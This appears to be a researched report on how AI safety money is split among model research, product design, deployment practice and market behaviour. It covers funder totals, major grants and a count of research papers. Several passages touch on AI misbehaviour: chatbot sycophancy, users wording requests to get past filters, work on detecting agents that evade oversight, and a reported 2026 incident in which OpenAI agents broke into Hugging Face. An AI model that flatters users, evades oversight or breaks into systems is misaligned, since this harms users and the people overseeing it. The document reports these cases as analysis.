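# The balance between technical research and deployment practice in AI safety funding

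## Four kinds of AI safety work and who pays for them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. It includes research on how AI models work and how to train them, as well as more practical work, such as deciding what a chatbot may remember about a child or keeping an engineer on call in case an automated assistant deletes the wrong files. Charitable foundations, governments, AI companies and investors pay for it. Some critics hold that their money goes mostly to research on models, and far too little to product design, system operations and how companies behave under competition. Whether the critics are right depends largely on which work is counted in each category, and the categories are hard to separate.

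In AI safety, a model is a program that has learned from data to turn an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. People usually use a model as part of a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large survey of the evidence (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat window.

### The four kinds of work

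Technical safety research covers making models behave as intended, understanding them and measuring what they can do. For example, a researcher might ask a chatbot several hundred questions that have no answer and count how often it makes one up. Alignment, the best-known branch, means getting a model to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether these intentions are the developer's, the user's or those of society at large. Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a particular output. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, run before or after the model goes into use.

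Product design covers choices about what users experience, such as tone, memory, default settings, age limits and features that prolong use. For example, the makers of a companion app, which simulates a friend or partner, decide whether the character should plead with a user who wants to log off.

Deployment practice is the work of running AI systems safely once they are in use, through access rights, monitoring, incident response and staff procedures. A clinic has a deployment practice if it lets its AI assistant read the appointment book but not cancel anything, and has a receptionist check the log each morning. AI companies also need one for internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization".

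Market behaviour is what companies do under competition, including release timing, pricing, advertising and disclosure. If a company cuts three weeks of testing so it can launch sooner after a rival announces a launch, its product may be less safe, even though no researcher, designer or operator decided to make it so.

These four headings classify what money buys, not the causes of harm, and one critic thinks even this much separation is misleading. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the previous edition of the international report, draws on the older engineering discipline of system safety to argue that safety depends on the whole arrangement of model, software, operators, users and rules, not just the model. For example, an accurate face-recognition system can reliably serve persecution. A wrong weather forecast doesn't have to endanger an aircraft, because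 live measurements correct it and pilots train for surprises. The 2025 edition defined safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and Dobbe objected that this considered only what a model produces. The 2026 edition refers to a system being unlikely to cause harm, which partly answers the objection, though its definition of a system still doesn't include people.

Dobbe also faults the drafters of Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI for assigning technical and non-technical measures to separate working groups, arguing that safety depends on how the two interact. This seems right as a claim about causes, but funders still have to choose which organisations to support, and a grant to an interpretability laboratory funds different work from a grant to a complaints desk.

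### Cases that resist sorting

Training on human ratings, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard alignment method. People compare a model's answers and mark the better ones, a second model learns to predict their marks, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. This method also helped turn programs that only continued text into assistants that the public wanted to use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a count of papers that provides much of the critics' evidence, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) credit applied alignment research with helping to bring Anthropic's and OpenAI's research and products to prominence.

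So a company that hires raters is paying for safety and sales at the same time. It is sensible to count inventing and studying the method as technical research, and writing the instructions to the raters (how warm an answer should be, when it should contradict the user) as product design. Outsiders can seldom separate the two from a company's accounts. Dobbe would not call the method safety work at all, because it only corrects a finished model, which may make the model more reliable but leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

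Filtering live conversations takes both technical research and deployment practice. In the usual set-up, as the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) describes it in *AI governance challenges part 2*, the application silently adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, to every request. A filter, often a small AI model itself, then checks requests and replies and blocks what looks harmful. Determined users can get round both the system prompt and the filter with cleverly worded requests. Building a filter that withstands attack is technical research, while running it is deployment practice, because somebody has to set the threshold, review what it blocks and respond to each new trick.

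Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, and took this as a sign that researchers tie safety to the model and neglect the product around it. Two of the four appear from their titles to be about vetting advertisements at Google. The search period included January 2025, but the four don't include a paper from that month, cited by Bengio and colleagues, in which Anthropic researchers tested filters against thousands of hours of attempts to bypass them. A count of four is too unreliable to be strong evidence either way.

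Suppose a company tests whether an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer with little supervision, can break into a practice network, and an engineer leaves that network connected to the internet. The test is an evaluation, so its cost counts as technical research. The engineer's mistake is a failure of sandboxing, which means restricting a system's power to affect the outside world. A second person checking the network settings might have prevented it, but a better test question would not have. This makes it a failure of deployment practice, even though no customers were involved.

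Chatbot flattery is the hardest of these cases to classify because it falls under all four kinds of work. Researchers call it sycophancy, the tendency to validate users even when that means giving them false or harmful information. Strauss and colleagues cite research that found models favour agreeable, well-written answers over better ones, probably because human raters do the same, which would make sycophancy an alignment problem. But a designer who asks for a warmer tone can also produce it. Staff who monitor live conversations can catch it or miss it, and a company that judges each release by how long users stay has a reason not to fix it.

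Strauss and colleagues had an AI model assign each paper to one of eight categories, using the category descriptions and the paper's title and abstract. The description of "Post-Deployment Risks and Model Traits" explicitly includes sycophancy, but the model put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment and other categories, and the researchers had to find them with a keyword search. Totals for "product" or "deployment" research depend on many such classifications.

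### Three distinctions that critics often merge

The kind of safety work, the severity of the harm it addresses and whether it happens before or after release are separate matters. Much of the criticism merges them, treating technical work as pre-release work on remote catastrophes and practical work as post-release work on everyday harm. If "practical" covers product design, deployment practice and market behaviour, every combination of kind, severity and timing occurs.

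| | Before public release | After public release |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work on everyday harm | Testing whether a model ranks equal job applicants differently by name | Measuring how often a live chatbot invents references |
| Technical work on catastrophic harm | Testing whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon | Developing ways to detect, in an agent's logs, attempts to evade oversight |
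| Practical work on everyday harm | Choosing the minimum age for a companion app | Staffing a desk that handles reports of self-harm conversations |
| Practical work on catastrophic harm | Limiting which employees may use an unreleased model without its filters | Closing the account of a customer who seeks help with a weapon |

Strauss and colleagues merge the columns with the rows. They call their alignment category "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)" and also describe testing and evaluation as pre-deployment. Yet when they used two AI models to review the testing papers, between 15 and 35 per cent dealt substantively with systems in use, and many were hard to classify. They trace the research agenda partly to commerce and partly to a philosophy of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, which brings in severity too. *AI Safety as a UX and Capitalism Problem*, an anonymous working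 paper of November 2025 ("UX" is user experience), merges these distinctions more bluntly. It offers a choice between technical alignment, which has a long timeline and concerns superintelligent systems, and institutional design, which has an immediate timeline and concerns present harm. Neither covers technical work on present harms, such as stopping today's chatbots from inventing medical references.

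People on the other side of the argument also define their categories in ways that suit them. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts only research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and explicitly excludes fairness, privacy and disinformation. It is a post from the effective altruism community, whose donors have long paid for this research. A critic who complained that its total includes nothing for everyday harms would be objecting to its definition. *AI safety needs to scale and here's how you can do it*, from the same community, lists tests for dangerous capabilities under "safety in deployment", along with cybersecurity. The same research can therefore count as neglected deployment work in one survey and as over-funded laboratory work in another.

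Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found a similar muddle in an older division in the field, between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns about AI. That division merged four questions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the systems are, how far off their effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme. Merging them confused the debate. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, for instance, attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, and two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon. The division also hid a neglected topic, the long-lasting effects of present-day systems, which is near-term in one sense and long-term in another. Practical work on catastrophic harm, the bottom row of the table, is liable to be overlooked in the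 same way, because people worried about catastrophe focus on research and people worried about products focus on everyday harm.

A system can be in use before it is released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes development, when a system is still being built, from internal deployment, which begins when it is performing tasks and producing value inside the company. Internally deployed systems can carry more risk than the public version of the same model. Employees may work with a "helpful-only" variant, built to comply with any request. The system may be able to change experimental code or start training other models, and no customer or journalist is there to notice when something goes wrong. Some systems are never released; *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) mentions uses in personnel, legal and research departments that can last a system's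 whole life. "Pre-deployment" is therefore best kept for the time before anyone, including company staff, uses a system for real work. By that definition, much of what critics call pre-deployment safety work deals with systems that are already deployed.

### Who pays, and for what

AI companies can pay for all four kinds of work, and only they can pay for some of it. Only the company can change a default in its own app, withdraw an employee's access or postpone its own launch. It also holds the telemetry, the records a running system produces, such as prompts, outputs, errors and usage figures. Strauss and colleagues complain that outside researchers have to rely on incidents that reach the press and a few collections of chat logs.

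Foundations give grants, mainly to universities, non-profit groups and individuals. Grants suit all kinds of research, including research on products. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, for example, paid for the study by Strauss and colleagues. A foundation can also pay for outside audits, incident databases or a campaign for a new law, but it cannot easily pay for a change inside a company that does not want one.

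Governments fund research and run their own testing bodies, and they can also require companies to pay for safety work. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours, according to Kwon and Casper. The public budget includes the cost of the office that reads the reports. The company bears the larger cost of noticing, investigating and writing up an incident, so that spending won't appear in any table of safety grants.

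Investors buy shares and expect a return, so they can support only safety work that customers will pay for, such as security tools, monitoring software, or filters for businesses that build on another company's model. *AI safety needs to scale and here's how you can do it* recommends security to founders for this reason, and points readers who prefer non-commercial research toward government bodies. Safeguards that mainly benefit people other than the buyer are harder to finance this way.

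Grants are the most visible funding for AI safety, and they tend to go to research. Deployment practice is largely paid for by the companies that run the systems, through payrolls under headings such as security, customer support or engineering. A small share of grants for deployment practice is therefore weak evidence that it receives a small share of overall spending.

### The critics' argument in four premises

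The critics differ in emphasis, but a full case for moving money has to establish four things:

1. Much of the harm from AI arises from product design, deployment practice and market behaviour.
2. Work on these gets a small share of the money and effort devoted to AI safety.
3. Companies will not supply enough of this work unprompted.
4. The next unit of money would do more good there than in technical safety research.

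In support of the first premise, Strauss and colleagues call commercial activity a major source of risk in deployed systems. *AI Safety as a UX and Capitalism Problem* links 233 incidents recorded in 2024 to identifiable design choices, such as a human-like persona or a uniformly confident tone, but describes the link as a correlation. A list of incidents can include only harm that has already happened, so someone who fears a catastrophe that has not happened yet will not accept the list as a fair sample of the harm at stake.

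The second premise is about shares of funding, so testing it requires a total, and the result can depend on how the hard cases above are classified. *The case for non-technical AI safety alignment growth* asserts that focus and funding go overwhelmingly to technical work. Strauss and colleagues support a similar claim with data, but they counted papers and citations rather than money.

They defend the third premise on economic grounds. A company that studies the harm its live product does creates evidence for lawsuits and regulators, so it has reason to study something else or keep the findings private. *AI Safety as a UX and Capitalism Problem* adds a list of five feasible safeguards that it describes as largely absent from deployed systems because they hinder growth: source citations, confidence indicators, step-by-step approval of an agent's actions, a record of those actions, and refusal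 of high-risk requests. The claim about refusals is hard to reconcile with Kwon and Casper, who describe refusal training and content filters as typical of systems offered to the public. Companies evidently do provide some safety unprompted, at least where failure would embarrass them, so the premise depends on what counts as "enough".

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* warns donors about a consequence of the same observation. If outside money removes the visible warning signs of a problem, it may also remove the pressure on others to spend on it, in which case the donor has replaced their effort and added little. The post exempts work that does not affect such signs, such as very ambitious alignment research or methods for verifying a treaty. If this is right, safeguards that a company would eventually have adopted for its own sake are a poor use of a donor's money,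 and donors should look for those it would never adopt on its own.

The fourth premise does not follow from the first three. Economists distinguish the average good that money has done so far from its marginal value, the good done by the next unit. Neglectedness, meaning how little others spend on a problem relative to its importance, is a reason to expect a high marginal value, because the cheapest improvements may not have been made yet. But there may be no organisation able to use the money, or the obstacle may be a law or business model that grants cannot change.

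The working paper, which comes closest to asserting all four premises, says that "resource allocation is inverted". But it proposes moving one per cent of what companies invest in making models more capable, and it expressly does not ask for less alignment research. Premise 4 is a stronger claim because it compares two uses of a safety budget. One can also accept most of the diagnosis and draw the opposite conclusion about money. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) compares AI with social media and with finance before the crash, where economic incentives spread poorly understood products faster than the public could grasp the danger. He recommends spending the money on alignment.

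## What funders pay for

Showing that product design and deployment practice get a small share of AI safety money requires adding up the money and sorting it by purpose. The sorting is harder because a typical entry in a foundation's public database gives a recipient, an amount, a date and a short title, which may just be "general support".

The quickest way to sort grants is by programme, which counts everything a funder pays out of its AI fund as AI safety. Sorting by recipient takes longer because somebody has to find out what each organisation does. It also puts each organisation's whole grant under one heading, so a laboratory that spends nine months on a training method and three months helping a company trace a security breach counts entirely as research. Sorting grant by grant avoids some of this misclassification, but only if the grant titles are informative.

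The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn financed alone until 2026, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025. One analyst sorted these grants by recipient and estimated that between $28.2 million and $30.6 million was for AI. The lower figure includes only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI, while the higher one also includes the full grant of every organisation that does some AI work. The range is narrow because work on AI is easy to tell from work on pandemics. The same method would probably give a much wider range for the split between technical research and deployment practice, because a single organisation often does both.

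### The main funders and their totals

The fullest recent list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund runs a website where donors fund AI safety projects, so its table of funders includes itself. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses, and the notes show how much their quality varies.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the figures |
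|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Public grant lists; a staff member's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A staff member's post; a target since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The 2026 figure is the top of its plan ("up to") |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | A job advertisement |
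| SFF | $35m | $64m | Published results; 2026 covers the main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own expectation for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | An estimate; private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | An announcement; an estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Running totals, extrapolated to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | An estimate from a pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
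| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Its own records, extrapolated to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Its predecessor's records; an estimate |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice, such as when a funder gives to an organisation that makes its own grants. Coefficient Giving made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants too. Coefficient, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72 per cent of the 2025 sum and 54 per cent of the 2026 sum, so an error in sorting its grants matters more than errors about all the small funders combined. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of SFF's 2026 round and is one of the funders of Lightcone Commons.

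In Manifund's profiles, no funder lists product design as a purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, which has a programme on young people, and the GTR fund, whose interests include AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour, come closest. The profiles do show funders supporting more than research on models. Astralis supports governance and international cooperation and is looking into oversight of AI companies. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include liability laws, labelling requirements and speed limits on AI development, all of which affect market behaviour. SFF recommended $63 million in its 2026 main round, more than twice the top of its estimate, and has separately announced a prize for safety inspections between rival laboratories.

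Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it will commit over $1 billion in 2026 if it stays on track. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments cover several years of spending. Field-building means attracting and training people, through courses, events, career grants and the like.

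Manifund's $409 million for 2025 is higher because it combines two public lists of grants, $324.3 million from Coefficient's main AI fund and $85 million from its fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risks. Neither list is stable or complete. The second fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had changed the date or category of some grants. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is larger than the main AI fund's total in its database, even though the heading for that figure doesn't mention policy, which has separate staff at Coefficient.

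That heading also makes the $351 million a poor base for calculating the technical share of AI safety funding. Its definition includes technical research but excludes policy work and most work on products, so the share will be high whatever the rest of the field is doing.

### Money from AI company shares

Funding may soon far exceed the 2026 totals. In September, Stan (2026) put the next wave of money at $40 billion a year in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, and linked it to two stock-market listings. That is more than twenty times the sum of Manifund's 2026 column, but it reflects hopes about future donors, not a budget. One of the listings took place on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of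 their equity.

The Center, which organised a public statement against Anthropic the day before, thinks this money will make safety organisations less willing to criticise the company. It also describes Anthropic's leadership as roughly the only funder of the AI safety field, which appears to conflict with Manifund's table, where most of the money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. The worry about influence can be valid without that claim, because a donor whose wealth consists of shares in an AI company has a financial reason to prefer research on models to a campaign about how the company prices, advertises or times its releases.

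Some funders have tried to guard against this. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient gives its equity in the AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

The same dependence makes the totals fragile. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed as well. One commenter on a draft thought the chance was "not that low". Long-term posts such as incident investigators would be awkward to fund from a safety budget that relies on these donors, because it could shrink quickly.

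### The 2024 count of Open Philanthropy's grants

In October 2024, an outside analyst spent a few hours categorizing the grants in the database of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient. The analyst separated policy grants from the rest, then sorted the rest into areas such as evaluations, interpretability, robustness (making models work reliably under unusual or hostile input) and field-building. The analyst categorized most grants by name alone, occasionally searching for more detail, and warned that there were certainly errors.

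The analyst's total for technical safety in 2024 was $28 million, of which 68 per cent, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models. Excluding evaluations, funding for technical safety had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2022. The analyst also separated "direct" work, which aims to make systems safer now, from "investment", which pays off later through trained people or better information, and classed most of the money as investment.

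This complaint differs from the one about products and operations. The analyst wanted more money for making models controllable, and feared that testing would show how dangerous systems were becoming without preventing anyone from building them. But the finding also bears on deployment practice, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability does some good if a company responds by restricting access, adding monitoring or delaying a release. The benefit of funding tests therefore depends on work that the test budget doesn't pay for.

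A member of the funder's staff agreed with most of the analysis but objected to two parts. First, 2024 had two months left and some approved grants were not yet on the website, so that year's figure was too low to compare with earlier years. Second, evaluations can persuade people to adopt safeguards, especially costly ones, by showing what models can do and how fast they are improving. The year the analyst counted was also unusual because many of its evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on testing language models. The 68 per cent therefore reflects that call more than a settled preference.

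The first objection considerably weakens the reported fall of 80 per cent. The second is a claim about how companies and governments react to test results, and the reply gave no examples of them reacting that way.

Coefficient now puts its commitments for 2024 at $168 million, six times the analyst's figure of $28 million for ten months. The two figures can both be right. At the same rate, the analyst's figure would have reached only about $34 million over twelve months, so the rest of the gap must come from approved grants that were not yet public and from the wider scope of Coefficient's figure, which includes security and field-building. Another reader of the analyst's count pointed out at the time that Open Philanthropy paid for much of its field-building through a separate programme on global catastrophic risks. Coefficient does not say in its post how much of the gap comes from each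 source.

The share of funding that goes to evaluations depends heavily on which total is used. The $19 million of evaluation grants is 68 per cent of $28 million but 11 per cent of $168 million. The second percentage is a minimum, since the larger total may include other evaluation grants. A critic and a defender of Coefficient could therefore cite very different percentages for the same year and both be correct.

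### Sorting four large awards

Coefficient names four recent AI awards in its 2026 post. The first is to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The second is to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory known for its work on AI control, or keeping a model from doing damage even if it tries to. The third is to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The fourth helps the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into safety work.

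| Award | Amount | Category by title | Another reasonable category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m | Technical research | None |
| Redwood Research | more than $70m over two years | Technical research | Deployment practice, in part |
| Epoch AI | $68m over three years | Information about AI | Technical research, for its benchmarks |
| Tsimerman's institute | $10m | Technical research | Field-building |

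The awards total about $308 million. Judging by title, $240 million of that, or 78 per cent, is for technical research. The share rises to 100 per cent if Epoch also counts as technical, and falls to 52 per cent if Redwood's grant counts as deployment practice and Tsimerman's as field-building. None of the money is for product design under any of these classifications.

Redwood's funding is hard to classify. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation. That was incident response, which is part of deployment practice, but a research grant paid for the organisation that did it. Stan reported that Redwood was then relying on an earlier grant of $36 million. Nobody would have classified any of that grant as incident response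 from its title. It would also be a mistake to classify all of the new award that way, since Redwood remains mainly a research laboratory.

The four awards are also a poor sample. Coefficient picked them to show that it now makes larger and faster grants, so they are bound to be large. Together they make up less than a third of what it expects to commit in 2026. Grants to help children's charities test companion apps would probably be far smaller and would not appear in such a list even if Coefficient had made fifty of them. Manifund adds that Coefficient's public database omits three of the four awards: Resolution, Redwood's new award and Tsimerman's institute. A count from the database would therefore be biased in a different way.

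Coefficient's call for new organisations, Project Tailwind, is better evidence of its priorities. It offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund, Coefficient automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. This rule selects by the severity of the harm, not the kind of work, so a team could apply to monitor unreleased models inside companies but not to stop chatbots from encouraging eating disorders. If Coefficient, the largest funder, pays for little product design, one likely reason is that most of the harm people associate with product design is not catastrophic. A critic who wants to change this has to argue with Coefficient about which harms matter most, not just show that product design is neglected.

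### Government research programmes

The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, pays for alignment research, which is technical almost by definition. In February 2026 it had over £27 million and made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute has also paid for work on systemic safety, which concerns AI in use across society.

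The £27 million includes private money. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also contribute, so adding the project to Manifund's table would count some of their money twice. The companies are willing to pay outsiders to study alignment, which is useful to all of them without embarrassing any one company.

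Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is further from everyday products. Its researchers want people, and later AI systems, to write a precise mathematical description of a real system, such as a power grid, and rules for what must never happen to it. An AI would then design a controller and supply a proof, checkable by a simple program, that the controller obeys the rules. The proof applies only to the system as described, so it would not cover a transformer failure that the description left out.

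Much of the work listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* is mathematical theory, in areas such as category theory and probability. But the programme also has one strand for sociotechnical integration, which considers how people and institutions would use the tools, and another for applications. Its current call for proposals is in cybersecurity. Sorting by programme puts the whole £59 million under technical research, which is mostly right but hides those strands. The finished tools are also supposed to protect critical systems while they operate, so technical research can lead to a deployment safeguard, though years may pass before anybody installs it.

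American public funding leans the same way. AI Forge, a joint programme of two federal research agencies, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Research agencies exist to fund research, so their budgets are weak evidence of whether governments neglect deployment. One would have to look at regulators and inspectors to judge that.

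### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that received a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025. It has more money than almost any other charity but very little record of funding safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued the stake at around $130 billion and reported that the Foundation gave away about $7.6 million in total in 2024. The Foundation has promised at least $1 billion for 2026, but this covers medicine and community projects as well as AI safety.

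Its safety work is called AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, holds a view close to the critics'. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he writes that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of models, and AI's impact on young people. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

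Of the work that large safety funders support, the strand on young people is the closest to product design. Observer described its aim as making tools safer for young users, but Zaremba's own account is more modest. The first grants are to support independent research on when AI helps or harms a child's development, and the results should then inform safety standards and "design principles" for any AI product. The grants therefore pay for evidence that a designer could use, but a company still has to act on it. This kind of research is neither technical safety research nor product design, so it does not fit a two-way division between "technical" and "practical" work.

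The strand on model safety includes public infrastructure for checking that models are safe once deployed. Because the strand's name sounds purely technical, anyone classifying strands by name would miss this deployment practice.

The size of each strand is unknown. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund could find no published list of the resilience grants, five months after Zaremba had described them as nearly final. The Foundation did name all 163 recipients of a separate $50 million fund in October, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026), but that fund helps local charities, arts groups and news organisations explore uses of AI, and is not safety spending in the usual sense. OpenAI the company has its own, smaller scheme for young people. In September it committed $5 million to outside research on users aged 13 to 17, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen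 development* (2026).

Both sets of grants involve a conflict of interest, because the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, which a study finding that ChatGPT harms teenagers could reduce. Independent researchers may report such a finding anyway, but outsiders can't judge whether the Foundation chose people likely to look for one until it publishes its grants.

### Humanity AI and the limits of "AI safety"

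Most surveys of safety funding leave out foundations that care about AI's effects on work, schools, culture and democracy. In October 2025, ten of them, including the Ford, Mellon and MacArthur foundations, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative. According to the MacArthur Foundation, one of the initiative's five priorities, security, includes holding those "building and deploying AI" to high standards, with driverless cars and automated lending as examples. Manifund's table doesn't list Humanity AI, though its spending would average $100 million a year, as much as Manifund expects from either Astralis or Macroscopic in 2026.

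Humanity AI's first joint grants came in May 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes $8 million for a first group of organisations and $10 million for a later open call. The first group had 12 organisations, according to the Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title. AI Civics will receive $3 million, apparently from the $8 million, to bring communities together in public libraries to discuss how they want AI used.

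Mellon lists nine grants of $500,000. Student Defense will write practical guidance for colleges that adopt AI, which is deployment practice on the customer's side. TechEquity will hold technology companies to account for economic harm, and the AI Now Institute will work on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, so both deal at least partly with market behaviour. The Center for Democracy and Technology will campaign for rules that protect civil rights. Other grants support journalism, foreign-policy analysis and a project on art and memory. None of the nine funds technical safety research or work on the design of a particular AI product.

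Whether this money belongs in the total depends on how the critics define AI safety, and they should use the same definition for harm and for funding. If the term includes everyday harm from products, as their argument about incidents requires, they should also count the foundations that pay to reduce that harm. Leaving these out makes the field look more technical than it is. If the term covers only catastrophic risk, they should exclude both Humanity AI and many of the chatbot harms that make the case for product design persuasive.

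Counting Humanity AI, at $100 million a year, would add only about five per cent to Manifund's 2026 total, and only part of that would go to product design, deployment practice or market behaviour rather than education or the arts. The ten foundations also make many of their grants separately, so the joint announcements cover only a fraction of the $500 million. But Humanity AI shows that safety surveys miss some practical work because the funders of that work use another name for it.

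### What companies spend themselves

The largest gap in all these counts is spending inside AI companies, which rarely disclose what their safety work costs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is a partial exception. It proposes that the public should be able to track three things, including how labs allocate computing power. Safety work took about six per cent of Anthropic's research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

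Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that would be about $356 million. If that estimate is roughly right, Anthropic spent as much on safety compute in six months as Coefficient committed to its whole technical safety, security and field-building portfolio in 2025.

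The exact number is doubtful for several reasons. One week in July may not resemble the preceding six months. The $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's everyday internal use of its own model, but the total used to calculate the six per cent may not. The number also excludes salaries and depends on what Anthropic counted as safety. For now the figure is the company's own, although Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measurements from inside.

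Even if this figure were exact, it would not settle the argument about deployment, because it is a share of research and development spending. The computing cost of filtering customers' live conversations probably falls under serving customers, for which Tom's Hardware reports $2.38 billion in the same half-year. The salaries of people who answer reports of self-harm or investigate stolen accounts would be somewhere in the payroll. Anthropic may spend more on such work than on safety research, or much less.

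The grant tables also omit several other kinds of spending. Coefficient has begun investing in companies as well as making grants, and the Against Malaria Foundation says that Coefficient expects these investments in AI and biosecurity to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Nvidia has promised British safety and security researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, which Manifund mentions but leaves out of its table. Customers also pay for deployment practice. A hospital that has a nurse check an AI system's summaries before they enter the patient's file pays for that work out of its ordinary wage bill and has no reason to report it as AI safety spending.

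## What researchers study and test

Much of the evidence that AI safety neglects products and operations comes from counting research papers as a substitute for measuring spending, which funders and companies don't itemise. Papers are easier to count than grants because they have titles, abstracts and authors who state their employers, and free databases list millions of them. The rest of the evidence comes from audits of safety tests, in which researchers check what the tests measure and what developers report.

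### How Strauss and colleagues counted

Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of research publications, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or "foundation model". They kept papers with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). OpenAlex contained no Anthropic papers and had only patchy coverage of OpenAI, so they added research from those two companies' websites. They did not do the same for Meta. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content.

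The researchers selected the safety papers in two stages. A search for words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy", "evaluation" and "trust" removed about half the sample. An OpenAI language model then read the title and abstract of each remaining paper and judged whether it was about making AI safer or more reliable. That left 1,178 papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The researchers do not report how often the model's judgements agreed with a human reader's.

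Many AI papers have dozens of authors at several institutions, so counting a paper once for each institution would exaggerate output. Strauss and colleagues instead gave each institution a fraction of a paper equal to its share of the authors. For example, *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has five authors, one at OpenAI and one at New York University. OpenAI and the university would each get a fifth of a paper, and the other three fifths would not be counted. The adjustment reduces the sample from 9,439 papers to 5,105, of which 3,578 are academic and 1,527 corporate.

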